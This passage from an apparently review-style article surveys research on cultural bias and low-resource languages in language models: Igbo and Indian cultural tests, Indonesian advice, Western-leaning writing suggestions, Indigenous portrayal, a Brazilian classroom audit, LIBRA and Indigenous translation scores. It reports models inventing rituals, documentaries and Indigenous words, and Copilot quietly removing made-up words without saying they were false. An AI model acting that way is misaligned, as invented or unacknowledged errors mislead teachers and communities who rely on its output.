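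*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the models' main problem was knowledge. Roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The researchers wrote 296 questions about Igbo culture and had native speakers verify them. They put each question to eight models, both as multiple choice with four options and as an open question requiring an explanation of two to four sentences. A typical question was how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts.

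The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, three versions of Llama (3.3 70B, 3.1 8B and 3 8B Lite), and AfriqueQwen 14B, which has extra training in African languages. An Igbo linguist graded the models' explanations for 59 of the questions. On those questions, GPT-4o mini picked the correct option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

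Weak Igbo does not explain the failures. Even when both the instructions and the questions were in English, the linguist classed 93% of the explanations as mainly invention and 4% as correct. For six of the eight models, asking the question in Igbo made no significant difference to cultural accuracy. Asking in Igbo mostly made the language worse, and the two smallest Llama models often broke down into repetition. Among the better models, fluency was almost unrelated to cultural accuracy. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 2 out of 2 for language quality and 0.06 out of 2 for cultural accuracy.

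The two studies measured different steps, which may be why they seem to disagree. A model can recognise a fact among four options, recall it when asked, or use it unprompted. In the Indian study, models often failed to use facts they could recall, while in the Igbo study they failed earlier, at recalling facts they could recognise. Even recognition may not have required much knowledge, since Uzor and colleagues attribute the high multiple-choice scores to pattern-matching. The topics also differed, and more has probably been written online about a statue at a war memorial than about the meaning of a broken kola nut.

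Gemini 2.0 Flash is a partial exception. Its score for cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo. The model had evidently learned things about Igbo culture that did not appear in its English answers, as we would expect if it were falling back on a cultural default.

Both explanations are therefore likely to be true, and how much each contributes depends on how much people have written about a culture. Adding a sentence of context to the prompt may fix the problem if the model is only following a default, but if the knowledge is missing, the model may just produce invented details that sound more confident.

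### What Barkin tested

The anthropologist Gareth Barkin has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years. In the article *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (Barkin, 2026), he describes a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a family dispute. ChatGPT answered in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin thought this was American advice, so he tested whether the pattern was general.

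He questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility, well-being and several hard-to-translate terms, such as *gotong royong* (communal mutual help). When he asked about *pendidikan*, or education, the answers focused on personal autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work, and largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian educational traditions have emphasised.

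Barkin's most telling example is *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as "shame" or "embarrassment", but anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models included this social meaning when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as a private emotion when he described a situation and used the word in passing. A typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

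This is the same gap that *TALES* found in stories, and it is Barkin's strongest evidence because each model's own definition shows what its advice left out. The article doesn't report the number of prompts, the model versions or the scoring method, so it offers an expert's observation of a pattern but can't show how common the pattern is. It also doesn't show what Indonesian users want. Some might prefer the advice about boundaries, and a model that always told Indonesians to preserve harmony would be stereotyping them.

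Barkin's comparison of models' answers supports the claim that advice written in correct Indonesian may not take Indonesian ideas into account. It gives less support to the announcement by the University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, that such tools are "thinking with an 'American mind,'" because answers alone cannot show how a model reached them.

### Suggestions in other people's writing

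A model's defaults can also enter text that a person is writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, who could press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. The others wrote without help.

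The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but the model still supplied an average of 53% of the text in the Indians' pieces and 42% in the Americans'.

The researchers compared the pieces using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content and wording. On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, the average similarity between an Indian and an American piece on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since a request for leave rarely mentions a dish or a festival, the suggestions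 had evidently changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Correcting the Indians' grammar does not seem to explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

Two pieces about the festival of Diwali illustrate this. The writer without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. The writer with suggestions also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but gave more space to family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, in a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Nothing in the second piece is false, but much of it could also describe Christmas.

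It is less certain whether the Indians moved towards American style in particular. Agarwal and colleagues compared writers in each country who had suggestions with writers in the other country who had none. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the claim about direction depends on the difference between them. The Indians' pieces also contained more of the model's text, which could have moved them further by itself. Agarwal and colleagues also tested for significance as if thousands of pairs of texts were independent, although they came from only 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are.

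The safest conclusion is that both groups moved towards a common style that was probably closer to American writing at the start. They did so even though they could reject any suggestion.

### Is "Western" the right word?

The Arabic-only models in CAMeL favoured Western items about as readily as the others, so a model can pick up this bias without English text. Naous and colleagues traced part of the bias to common sources of Arabic training text. According to Rathore, they found that Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-leaning of the sources they examined, so a text's language doesn't reliably indicate its cultural content.

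In other failures, the model defaulted to a dominant, better-known Indian tradition rather than a Western one. In the Indian stories, a wedding in Kolkata had *rangoli*, the floor art known across India, where a Bengali would speak of *alpana*. Morning music at a temple in Kerala was Carnatic, the famous classical style of the south, although the local temple music is *sopanam*. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people also contained about one more error than those set in cities of over a million.

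Some wrong answers to the Igbo questions gave a Western interpretation, while others gave a Yoruba or Hausa custom or a stereotype about Africa in general. One question concerned a proverb about sharing resources first through the extended family and then within the nuclear one, and its Western answer recommended equal portions for every individual. When the models explained Igbo culture in English, however, their most common error was inventing details, such as rituals, that were neither Igbo nor Western. Shallow description was the second most common error, and Western defaults were third.

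Chinese models have defaults too. Barkin, citing other research, says that DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a disagreement at work, while Western models recommend speaking directly in private. GPT-4o's suggestion of sushi is "Western" only in the sense that sushi is popular in American cities.

The term "Western bias" fits best when a model gives advice or fills in a setting the prompt left unstated. When the prompt names a place, the model is more likely to describe it as an outsider would or to use the customs of a larger neighbour. A reviewer told to check only for Western bias could easily approve borrowed customs such as the *rangoli*.

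### Human judges and automatic scores

Rathore tried to measure how faithfully models retell oral and literary traditions without using human judges. The study covered classical Tamil Sangam poetry, Bengali folk tales, and the Pabuji epic, which priest-singers in Rajasthan perform in front of a painted scroll. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short texts from nine prompts, and embedding software compared each text with 42 authentic passages in English translation.

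On average, the models' texts were more similar to their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so their output differed by tradition. But each model's texts for different traditions also resembled one another (0.52 to 0.66), which Rathore took as a sign that the models had partly merged the traditions into one kind of Indian story. This conclusion is plausible but hard to check, because the study does not report how similar authentic passages from different traditions are to one another.

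The result for regional languages is even weaker. With prompts in the regional language, similarity to the authentic texts fell from 0.73 to 0.47 for the Rajasthani epic, from 0.62 to 0.50 for the Tamil poetry and from 0.67 to 0.39 for the Bengali tales. However, the software compared Hindi, Tamil and Bengali texts with English translations, and it had been trained mainly on English. Rathore acknowledges that this mismatch probably exaggerates the fall. A text could also score highly by repeating names from the Rajasthani epic, such as Pabuji and Marwar, without sounding anything like it, which a person who knew the epic would notice.

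A language model used as a judge can miss cultural errors that a human expert catches. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade 1,238 explanations that the Igbo linguist had also graded. Their agreement was 0.83 on language quality but only 0.11 on cultural accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's average mark for cultural accuracy was 0.57 out of 2, compared with the linguist's 0.05. Gemini gave few correct explanations itself, so it was poorly equipped to recognize when other models had made theirs up.

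Automatic methods have the advantage of comparing far more text than a single reader can. In another study that Rathore describes, Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone resolves a minor conflict in a small community by reconnecting with tradition. A local reader might find nothing wrong with any one of these stories, and could miss the repetition when checking drafts one at a time.

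Human judgment is also uncertain. A single linguist graded all the Igbo explanations and gave each one the same mark for cultural accuracy as for cultural richness, so the second score adds no information. In the Indian study, two people independently checked some of the standalone questions. They agreed 77.5% of the time on whether a question contained a cultural element, and 68.5% of the time on whether it had a single clear answer.

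## How do language models portray Indigenous peoples?

Researchers have compared language models with people in more than a hundred countries, but have done much less to test how models portray the Indigenous peoples within those countries. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025), a review from Southern Cross University in Australia, found no peer-reviewed studies of generative AI and Indigenous communities in higher education. The direct evidence comes mainly from the United States, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand. Most of the studies are small or used models that developers have since replaced. Several have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether a model portrays Indigenous people worse than it portrays others.

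### Stories about Americans

One way to study how a model portrays a people by default is to use prompts that don't mention them. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 prompts for very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in their relationships, such as a story about a doctor caring for a patient in need. None of the prompts mentioned race. The researchers ran each prompt 1,000 times on each of five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and collected 500,000 stories.

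The term "Native American" came up in 109 of the results, and in 68 it was only a topic for a history class. Native American characters had the more powerful role 19 times, and in 18 of those they were teaching an old craft or hobby, such as making dreamcatchers. The word "Inuit" appeared 13 times, 12 of them describing sick patients. In one story, a doctor named James struggles through the night in an Alaskan village to save an Inuit elder, despite "unfamiliar cultural practices". The elder has no name and never speaks, but gives James a "grateful smile".

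Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, looked more closely at the 150,000 stories set in classrooms. Of the 47 that mentioned Native Americans, more than three-quarters treated them as a subject of historical study. One of the few Native American students was Ben, an economics prodigy from Chicago who "defied stereotypes", won a national contest and went to Harvard. The story is flattering, but it treats a Native American's talent for economics as surprising.

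The low totals are weaker evidence of erasure than they seem. Stories this short seldom state a character's race, so Shieh and colleagues estimated it from first names, mostly using Florida voter records. This method works poorly for Native Americans, because most of them have first names that are also common among other Americans. A character called Sarah could be Navajo, although few readers would picture her that way. The characters' roles are more revealing than the totals, because Native American characters had a narrower range of roles than others. Sarah, the most common name for a student, was the star pupil 10,925 times and the struggling one 5,939 times. The characters whom the models identified as Native American mostly lived in the past or passed on something from it.

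A similar stereotype appears in AI-generated images. According to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*, a researcher found that images made with Sora showed Māori life before colonisation as unchanging and colonisation as peaceful.

### The Brazilian audit

Brazilian law requires schools to teach Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous history and culture. In *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais*, written for the Brazilian children's organisation Instituto Alana, Tarcízio Silva (2025) audited how well seven popular AI services support this teaching. Four were American (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI), one was Chinese (DeepSeek) and two were Brazilian (Amazônia IA and Maritaca AI). Silva used the free versions in September and October 2025 and ran each prompt five times on every service, for a total of 35 answers per prompt.

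In the main test, Silva asked for a list of one musician from each Brazilian state, with a short description of each, for a high-school activity. Silva then asked for a Black musician from each state, and finally for an Indigenous one. At least one error appeared in 77.1% of the general answers, 87.5% of those about Black musicians and about 98% of those about Indigenous musicians. For example, Meta AI named Daiara Tukano as the Indigenous musician from Tocantins but described her as a visual artist.

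The services also got most of the general lists wrong (77.1%), so it would be misleading to cite the 98% figure alone as evidence that they failed because the subject was Indigenous. For example, Amazônia IA placed Banda Eva, a band from the northeastern state of Bahia, in the southern state of Santa Catarina. Long lists are also hard to get entirely right. Brazil has 26 states and a federal district, so a service that was right about each of them 95% of the time would make at least one mistake in three lists out of four.

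A baseline of 77.1% also leaves little room for a higher score, so the gap of 21 percentage points may understate how much worse the Indigenous lists were. The error rates for each region are more informative. In the Southeast, which includes São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, 37% of the general answers contained an error. In the other regions, the general rate was mostly above 50%. The rate for Indigenous musicians was between 71% and 83% in every region.

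The number of answers behind each percentage is less clear. The 77.1% matches 27 of 35 answers, but no whole number out of 35 gives 87.5%, so Silva may have left some answers out or divided them up. Silva writes that only one of the Indigenous lists was free of errors, whereas Alana's *O algoritmo que discrimina*, a summary published in 2026, reports an error rate of 100%. If there were 35 answers in each group, the difference between the general and Indigenous lists is seven answers. The answers were also not independent, since each service answered the same prompt five times.

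According to Silva's annex on methods, he gave the services the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases, so harsh marking does not explain the high rates. He accepted Caetano Veloso, who is from Bahia, as a musician from Rio de Janeiro because Veloso had lived there. He also accepted an Indigenous artist for a state if the artist's people were present in more than one state.

Some answers named no musicians for much of a region. Silva counted an answer as a "generalised absence" if the service reported finding nobody for more than half of the region's states. This never happened with the general prompt.

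| Region | Answers reporting no Black musicians | Answers reporting no Indigenous musicians |
|---|---|---|
| North | 23% | 29% |
| Northeast | 3% | 26% |
| Centre-West | 20% | 20% |
| Southeast | 3% | 23% |
| South | 34% | 29% |

These percentages fit a total of 35, so 29% means ten answers. The services nearly always found Black musicians in the Northeast and Southeast, but in every region they often failed to find Indigenous ones. The North has one of the two highest failure rates for Indigenous musicians, even though it has the largest Indigenous population of any region in Brazil.

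Models built in Brazil had the same problem. Maritaca AI replied that it could not make the list because information on Indigenous artists was not available for every state. Amazônia IA replied that not all states had recognised Indigenous artists. Indigenous people live in every Brazilian state, but both answers make a gap in the model's knowledge look like a fact about the country. A teacher who believed them might abandon the activity. Silva's report pools results from the seven services, so it doesn't show whether the Brazilian ones did better or worse overall.

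The audit counts both invented musicians and admissions of ignorance as errors, though an admission of ignorance is arguably more useful to a teacher. A service that became more cautious about Indigenous musicians could therefore score no better than one that made them up. Silva noticed that some services searched the web more often when the prompt named a racial or ethnic group, sometimes taking more than ten times as long, but the error rates for those prompts were still higher.

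In another test, Silva asked for a lesson plan about careers that used one Brazilian professional as an example. The 35 answers named 23 different people when the prompt did not specify a group, 20 when it asked for a Black professional and only eight when it asked for an Indigenous one. ChatGPT and Gemini both suggested Sônia Guajajara, then minister of Indigenous peoples. She is a sensible choice for any one lesson, but pupils might conclude that there are few other Indigenous professionals.

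Two services also offered historical figures as Black role models, including Zumbi dos Palmares, who died in 1695. The prompt may partly explain this. Silva asked the services to consider Black and Indigenous people's contributions to Brazilian history, but the general prompt didn't mention history, so the prompts differed in more than the groups they asked about.

In the last test, Silva asked for five interesting objects connected with mathematics for a class of eleven-year-olds. None of the 35 answers to this general request included an Indigenous object. When Silva asked for Indigenous objects, Grok suggested the quipu, a system of knotted cords used by the Inca, who lived in the Andes, not in Brazil. The quipu, like the *rangoli* at the Bengali wedding, comes from a better-known neighbouring culture.

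### Asking for a Welcome to Country

Many public events in Australia begin with a Welcome to Country or an Acknowledgement of Country. A Welcome invites visitors onto a people's own land, so only the Traditional Owners of that land, usually represented by an Elder, or someone they authorise can give one. Anyone can give an Acknowledgement, which pays respect to the Traditional Owners. If a teacher asks a model to write a Welcome, a good answer would explain the difference and suggest contacting the Traditional Owners.

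For *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and "respectful" but gave guidance for an Acknowledgement, which it still called a Welcome. A teacher who relied on this guidance could end up claiming to welcome people to someone else's land. Copilot explained the difference between the two but included invented words from a supposed Indigenous language in the Acknowledgement. When the researchers challenged the words, Copilot removed them without stating that they were false.

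The researchers also asked ChatGPT for lesson plans. For a physics class, it suggested comparing Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", as if Indigenous knowledge could not be scientific. For a lesson on the Second World War, it told students to write as an Indigenous person and to "emphasise empathy". Alterator and colleagues warn that, without a well-informed teacher, such an exercise could produce racist portrayals and hurt Indigenous students. ChatGPT also listed documentaries that did not exist and, when asked about them, gave advice on finding them.

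The researchers judged the outputs against two existing guides to choosing Indigenous teaching materials, YARNS and the AIATSIS Guide, which include questions about who created a resource and whether it credits the people whose knowledge it uses. The models consistently failed. Part of that failure was unavoidable under these guides, because a text a model generates has no Indigenous author to credit, however accurate it is. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* presents this separation of knowledge from its authors and custodians as a central finding of the full study, published in the *British Journal of Sociology of Education*.

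The article gives striking examples but no failure rates. It also says ChatGPT might respond to a request for a Welcome by warning that only an Elder can deliver one, so the answer evidently varies. The fake documentaries are weak evidence of bias, since models have invented sources on many subjects. The confusion over the Welcome is more specific, because it concerns who has the authority to speak. Even a flawless script would not entitle the teacher to give a Welcome.

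### Writing as a First Nations person

McMaster, Morrison and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct form of the same problem in *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation*. They told AI tools to write as an Australian First Nations person, an instruction they acknowledge is itself problematic. The four researchers then used collaborative autoethnography, in which researchers record their own responses to something and analyse them together.

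Researchers found the tools' outputs superficial, generalised and culturally insensitive. The tools tended to merge hundreds of distinct peoples into one First Nations identity, and often drew on Western stories about First Nations people instead of First Nations worldviews. The researchers also worried that the tools were appropriating knowledge and stories that belonged to First Nations communities.

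One strength of the method is that someone familiar with the culture can recognise an insensitive passage and explain what is wrong with it, which a word count cannot do. The team made the standpoint of First Nations academics explicit in the title of its earlier conference presentation, *First Nation academics’ perspectives on misappropriating generative AI outputs* (Morrison, McMaster and colleagues, 2024). But four academics cannot speak for all First Nations people, and knowing that a machine had written the text may have affected how they read it.

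The persona instruction also makes a caricature more likely. When Durmus and colleagues told a model to answer as a Russian, it exaggerated how much Russians agreed with one another. A model told to write as a white Australian farmer might produce something just as shallow, and McMaster and colleagues report no such comparison. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that these outputs are unfit to represent First Nations people than that the tools portray First Nations people worse than other groups. The presentation date suggests that the team had examined at least some of the outputs by November 2024, so the findings may not describe current models.

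### What LIBRA measures

Larger tests of bias usually measure whether a model prefers a sentence that contains a stereotype to one that contradicts it. Most use American stereotypes. In *LIBRA*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a test for New Zealand with 167,712 cases drawn from 367,384 local news articles and broadcast transcripts.

Each case has three versions of a sentence. The first is the original media sentence, which names a social group. The second swaps in a contrasting group, and the third swaps in an unrelated term that makes little sense. A fair model that understands the language should assign about the same probability to the first two and a low probability to the third. Pang and colleagues measure the difference between the first two with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the quantity under the square root in the similarity formula for surveys.

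Asking a model to continue a sentence only tests for stereotypes if the model interprets the sentence correctly. New Zealand English includes many Māori words, such as *karani*, which means "granny". When Pang and colleagues asked models to continue a sentence beginning "My karani", Llama 3 wrote about a noisy 3D-printed machine and GPT-2 about iced coffee. A model that takes *karani* for a drink may show no stereotype of Māori grandmothers, but only because it misinterprets the word.

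They therefore added a "beyond knowledge boundary" score. They listed the words in the test sentences that do not appear in English dictionaries, asked each model what the words meant, and compared its answers with official definitions:

knowledge score = number of local words the model defined correctly ÷ number of local words tested

A high score is good, despite the name. Of the 13 models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did best, defining 7.31% of the words correctly. The largest version of GPT-2 defined 1.45% correctly. If a model defined a word incorrectly, the researchers marked the sentences containing it as invalid for the bias test.

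Pang and colleagues then combined everything into one score:

overall score = L × [K × (1 − D) + (1 − K) × K]

L is the share of cases in which the model avoids the unrelated term, K is the knowledge score, and D is the divergence. All three range from 0 to 1. For Llama 3, L was 0.7748, K was 0.0731 and D was 0.0335, so the overall score was about 0.107. A model that shows no knowledge of the local words scores zero overall, even if it is unbiased.

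When K is this low, vocabulary affects the ranking more than bias does. The large version of BERT, a 2018 model, showed more bias than the large version of its successor, RoBERTa (a divergence of 0.473 against 0.398). BERT still got a better overall score (0.059 against 0.035) because it scored higher on local vocabulary. A school that chose a model by its overall score could therefore choose the more biased one.

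LIBRA is large and uses real local sentences, and local cultural experts reviewed the cases. But it provides less evidence about Māori than its origins suggest. About 73% of the cases concern age, and only 10.65% concern race or ethnicity. The paper gives no separate bias score for Māori. Removing sentences with unfamiliar words may also remove many of those most closely connected with Māori life.

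The models are also old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the Llama model was small even for 2024. Today's leading models would probably recognise far more of the words, so 7.31% is not a current estimate. Even for newer models, a low bias score is meaningful only if the model understands the text.

### Text about patients

Studies of bias in AI-written health text have mostly compared larger groups, so the sick Inuit elders in the American stories are among the few Indigenous patients in this research.

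Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, gave four models the records of 100 hospital encounters with HIV patients and asked for discharge instructions. They made each request four times, changing only whether the record described the patient as African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White. They found no significant differences between any two groups in emotional tone, subjectivity, reading difficulty or the most common words, but the study included no Indigenous patients.

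In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven services built on more recent models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, on questions about childhood obesity. They compared White children with Black, Asian and Hispanic children, but again included no Indigenous group. All seven services passed the check for stigmatising language every time, but most rated Black and Hispanic children at higher risk than White children on most topics, although the prompts stated that all other conditions were equal. The services also did poorly on cultural fit when the prompt gave no demographic details. Inoffensive wording is therefore a poor guide to whether health advice treats groups fairly or suits their circumstances.

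Some evidence suggests that language models underrepresent Indigenous people in teaching materials. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a scoping review, describes a study of AI-written cases for teaching the care of older people. Indigenous people had limited representation in the cases, most of which took place in a hospital or a primary care office. A student who learned only from such cases might get little practice in caring for an Indigenous elder, or in treating anyone at home in a remote community.

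Researchers could easily add Māori or Navajo patients to Hanna and colleagues' design, but its measures would not capture much of what matters for cultural safety. A leaflet telling families that staff would dispose of the placenta would score well for tone and readability. Identical text for every group would also count as a good result, even if it left out something important to one group, such as the option of seeing an Aboriginal health worker. A useful study would need Indigenous patients to read the instructions and say what was missing.

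## How well do language models handle Indigenous languages?

A clinic writing a leaflet for Indigenous families may want it in the families' language as well as in English. Most Indigenous languages are low-resource, meaning developers have little digital text or speech in them for training models. A chatbot will often produce a translation anyway, and staff who can't read the language can't tell whether it is right.

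### Fluent text from very little data

In April 2026, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander high-school students visiting the Australian National University (ANU) made a small language model by hand. Their training text was *Ngurrparringu* ("Forgotten"), a poem by Matt Heffernan in Luritja, a language of central Australia. ANU's *Luritja resampled* describes the method. The students cut the poem into words and sorted them into buckets, so that the bucket for each word held all the words that came straight after it in the poem. To write something new, they chose a first word, drew a second from its bucket, drew a third from the second word's bucket, and so on. The probability of each draw was:

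probability that B follows A = times B follows A in the poem ÷ times any word follows A

For example, if "wind" was followed by another word four times in the poem, and one of those times the word was "lonely," the students would draw "lonely" a quarter of the time.

One group of students produced several lines of Luritja, which Heffernan translated on the spot. Part of his translation reads "I will become an old man, towards homes going". The lines are odd in places, but they sound like a poem about ancestors and Country because every word came from such a poem. The students didn't need to know any Luritja to produce the lines, and others who didn't know it could easily have mistaken the lines for Heffernan's own work.

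Commercial models use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one, and with enough text they learn grammar and facts. With too little text, they may learn which words usually go together but not which statements are true. ANU's summary, "No representation in, no representation out", is right for languages that are missing from the training text. If the training text includes a little of a language, the model can instead produce writing that looks like that language but may be wrong.

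*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, contains several examples in te reo Māori (the Māori language). The researchers tested downloadable models released between 2019 and 2024. When they asked Falcon 7B in Māori to write a poem about the city of Hamilton, it replied in English about a cultural tourism business called Tuhia. The first word of the request was *tuhia*, which is Māori for "write".

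A version of Meta's Llama 2 that researchers had trained further on Māori text described the Treaty of Waitangi in a plausible Māori sentence. It gave the correct date, 1840, but wrongly named the parties as the governments of India and Asia. A reviewer who knew no Māori might recognise "1840" and "Waitangi" and approve the answer.

### Tokenisation

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers commonly build this vocabulary with a program that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while most Luritja words have to be split into several smaller pieces.

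The students' Luritja text included the phrase *ngurrangka nyinangu*, which Heffernan translated as "stayed on Country". The exact pieces vary between models, so the split in the middle row of this table is invented but realistic.

| | Pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| English | stayed · on · Country | 3 |
| Luritja, using a mostly English vocabulary | ng · ur · rang · ka · ny · in · ang · u | 8 |
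| Luritja, split by meaning | ngurra (Country) · ngka (on) · nyina (stay) · ngu (past tense) | 4 |

AI companies usually charge by the token, so in this example the Luritja phrase would cost 2.7 times as much as the English one. It would also take longer to generate and use up more of the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. For the standard Llama 3 models that the Waikato team tested, that limit was about 8,000 tokens, which is enough for about 8,000 English words at one token each but only about 2,000 Luritja words at four tokens each.

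The split can also reduce quality. The piece "rang" combines the end of the Luritja word for Country with the start of the ending that means "on", and is also the past tense of "ring" in English. The model has to learn what the whole sequence means from a few examples. Splitting words by meaning makes this easier, but the model still needs enough text to learn what each part does.

Some models' vocabularies lack the necessary letters. Māori marks long vowels with a macron, which is all that distinguishes *tangata* (person) from *tāngata* (people). In the Waikato tests, researchers asked for a translation of "Hine and Moana, these kits are yours", where "kits" are woven baskets. A version of Google's T5, a model originally trained only on English, dropped the long vowel and wrote "tngata". T5's multilingual successor, mT5, spelled the words correctly, including the macrons, but its translation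 means roughly "Hine, Moana, these treasures that follow". It leaves out the baskets and the fact that they belong to Hine and Moana.

### Scores for translation

The workshop AmericasNLP runs competitions in language technology for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. In 2025, teams built systems to translate between Spanish and 13 of these languages. De Gibert, Pugh and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation*, scored the results with chrF++, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. It counts the short strings of characters and words that the two have in common:

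score = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

P is the share of the machine's strings that also appear in the human translation, and R is the share of the human translation's strings that the machine produced, each averaged over strings of different lengths. If P is 0.40 and R is 0.30, the score is 31.6. A system that gets a word's stem right but its ending wrong receives partial credit, which matters because many of these languages carry a lot of meaning in word endings.

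The table shows the best score for each language, including those of the organisers' own system.

| Language | Speakers | From Spanish | Into Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 7.2 million | 32.7 | 37.2 |
| Guarani | 6.5 million | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Aymara | 1.7 million | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Nahuatl | 1.6 million | 22.4 | 26.4 |
| Wayuunaiki | 420,000 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
| Otomí | 300,000 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
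| Asháninka | 74,500 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| Rarámuri | 70,000 | 16.0 | 19.7 |
| Awajun | 53,400 | 36.8 | 38.4 |
| Wixarika | 35,000 | 28.3 | 26.3 |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 26,000 | 25.8 | 47.8 |
| Bribri | 7,000 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| Chatino (one variety) | 5,000 | 36.5 | 35.8 |

These translation scores are weak evidence about whether the number of speakers matters, because the languages were tested on different kinds of text. Chatino scored higher than Quechua in translation from Spanish, although it has fewer speakers, but its test sentences came from Mexican court proceedings, which probably repeat many phrases. The Wayuunaiki test used Jules Verne's *Journey to the Center of the Earth* and a Beatrix Potter story. The Wayuunaiki training text included the Bible, grammar books and the Colombian constitution, which are poor training material for translating either work.

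For ten of the languages (all except Awajun, Chatino and Wayuunaiki), the organisers used translations of the same sentences. Of these ten languages, the three with the most speakers, Guarani, Quechua and Aymara, had the highest scores for translation from Spanish. Nahuatl scored lower than Bribri, although it has more than 200 times as many speakers. Nahuatl has over 30 varieties. The organisers trained their system on several, including colonial-era Nahuatl, but tested it on Huasteca Nahuatl. They tested Otomí, which scored lowest, in a variety with fewer than 460 speakers. A language with many speakers can therefore still have little text in the variety that a particular community uses.

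The organisers' system was the best for 12 of the 13 languages when translating from Spanish, and for 12 of the 13 when translating into it. The system was NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, trained further on all 13 languages together. A team from George Mason University tried to improve its own NLLB translations with GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model. For each sentence, the team gave it the NLLB draft, a dictionary translation of every word, two example translations and an entire grammar book. When translating from Spanish, the average score fell from 21.95 with NLLB to 18.81 with GPT-4o mini added. When translating into Spanish, the scores were almost equal, at 26.62 and 26.41.

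De Gibert and colleagues conclude that language models can help when translating into Spanish, which is far more common in their training data. But translation into Indigenous languages seems to have reached a "performance plateau" with the data available to the workshop. A clinic can therefore rely more on a model to give the gist of a Guarani message in Spanish than to write the reply in Guarani. Staff who read Spanish can at least notice if the translation makes no sense.

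The AmericasNLP 2026 competition asked for captions in five languages for images of Indigenous cultures. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) reports on 27 systems from eight teams. According to Dhawan at the University of Florida, the organisers first ranked the systems by chrF++, and people then judged the best ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The Florida team won overall by coming second in every language. Its paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026), explains the advantage of looking up relevant examples and adding them to the prompt, so that a model does not rely only on its training. In Yucatec Maya, the judges ranked a GPT-5.5 entry first, although its team had neither trained it for the task nor shown it any examples.

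Bui and colleagues still call the task "largely unsolved". The best captions were understandable but lacked detail and, more importantly, cultural grounding. A caption such as "a woman is holding a cloth" might be correct Maya but omit what the cloth is for. The Igbo results were similar, in that good language did not indicate cultural accuracy.

Developers are also adding languages quickly. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) presents an open translation system for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, and cites another 2026 paper on translation for 1,600 languages. Such totals show how many languages a system attempts but not how well it translates each one, so a community still needs a score for its own variety.

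### When machine text becomes training text

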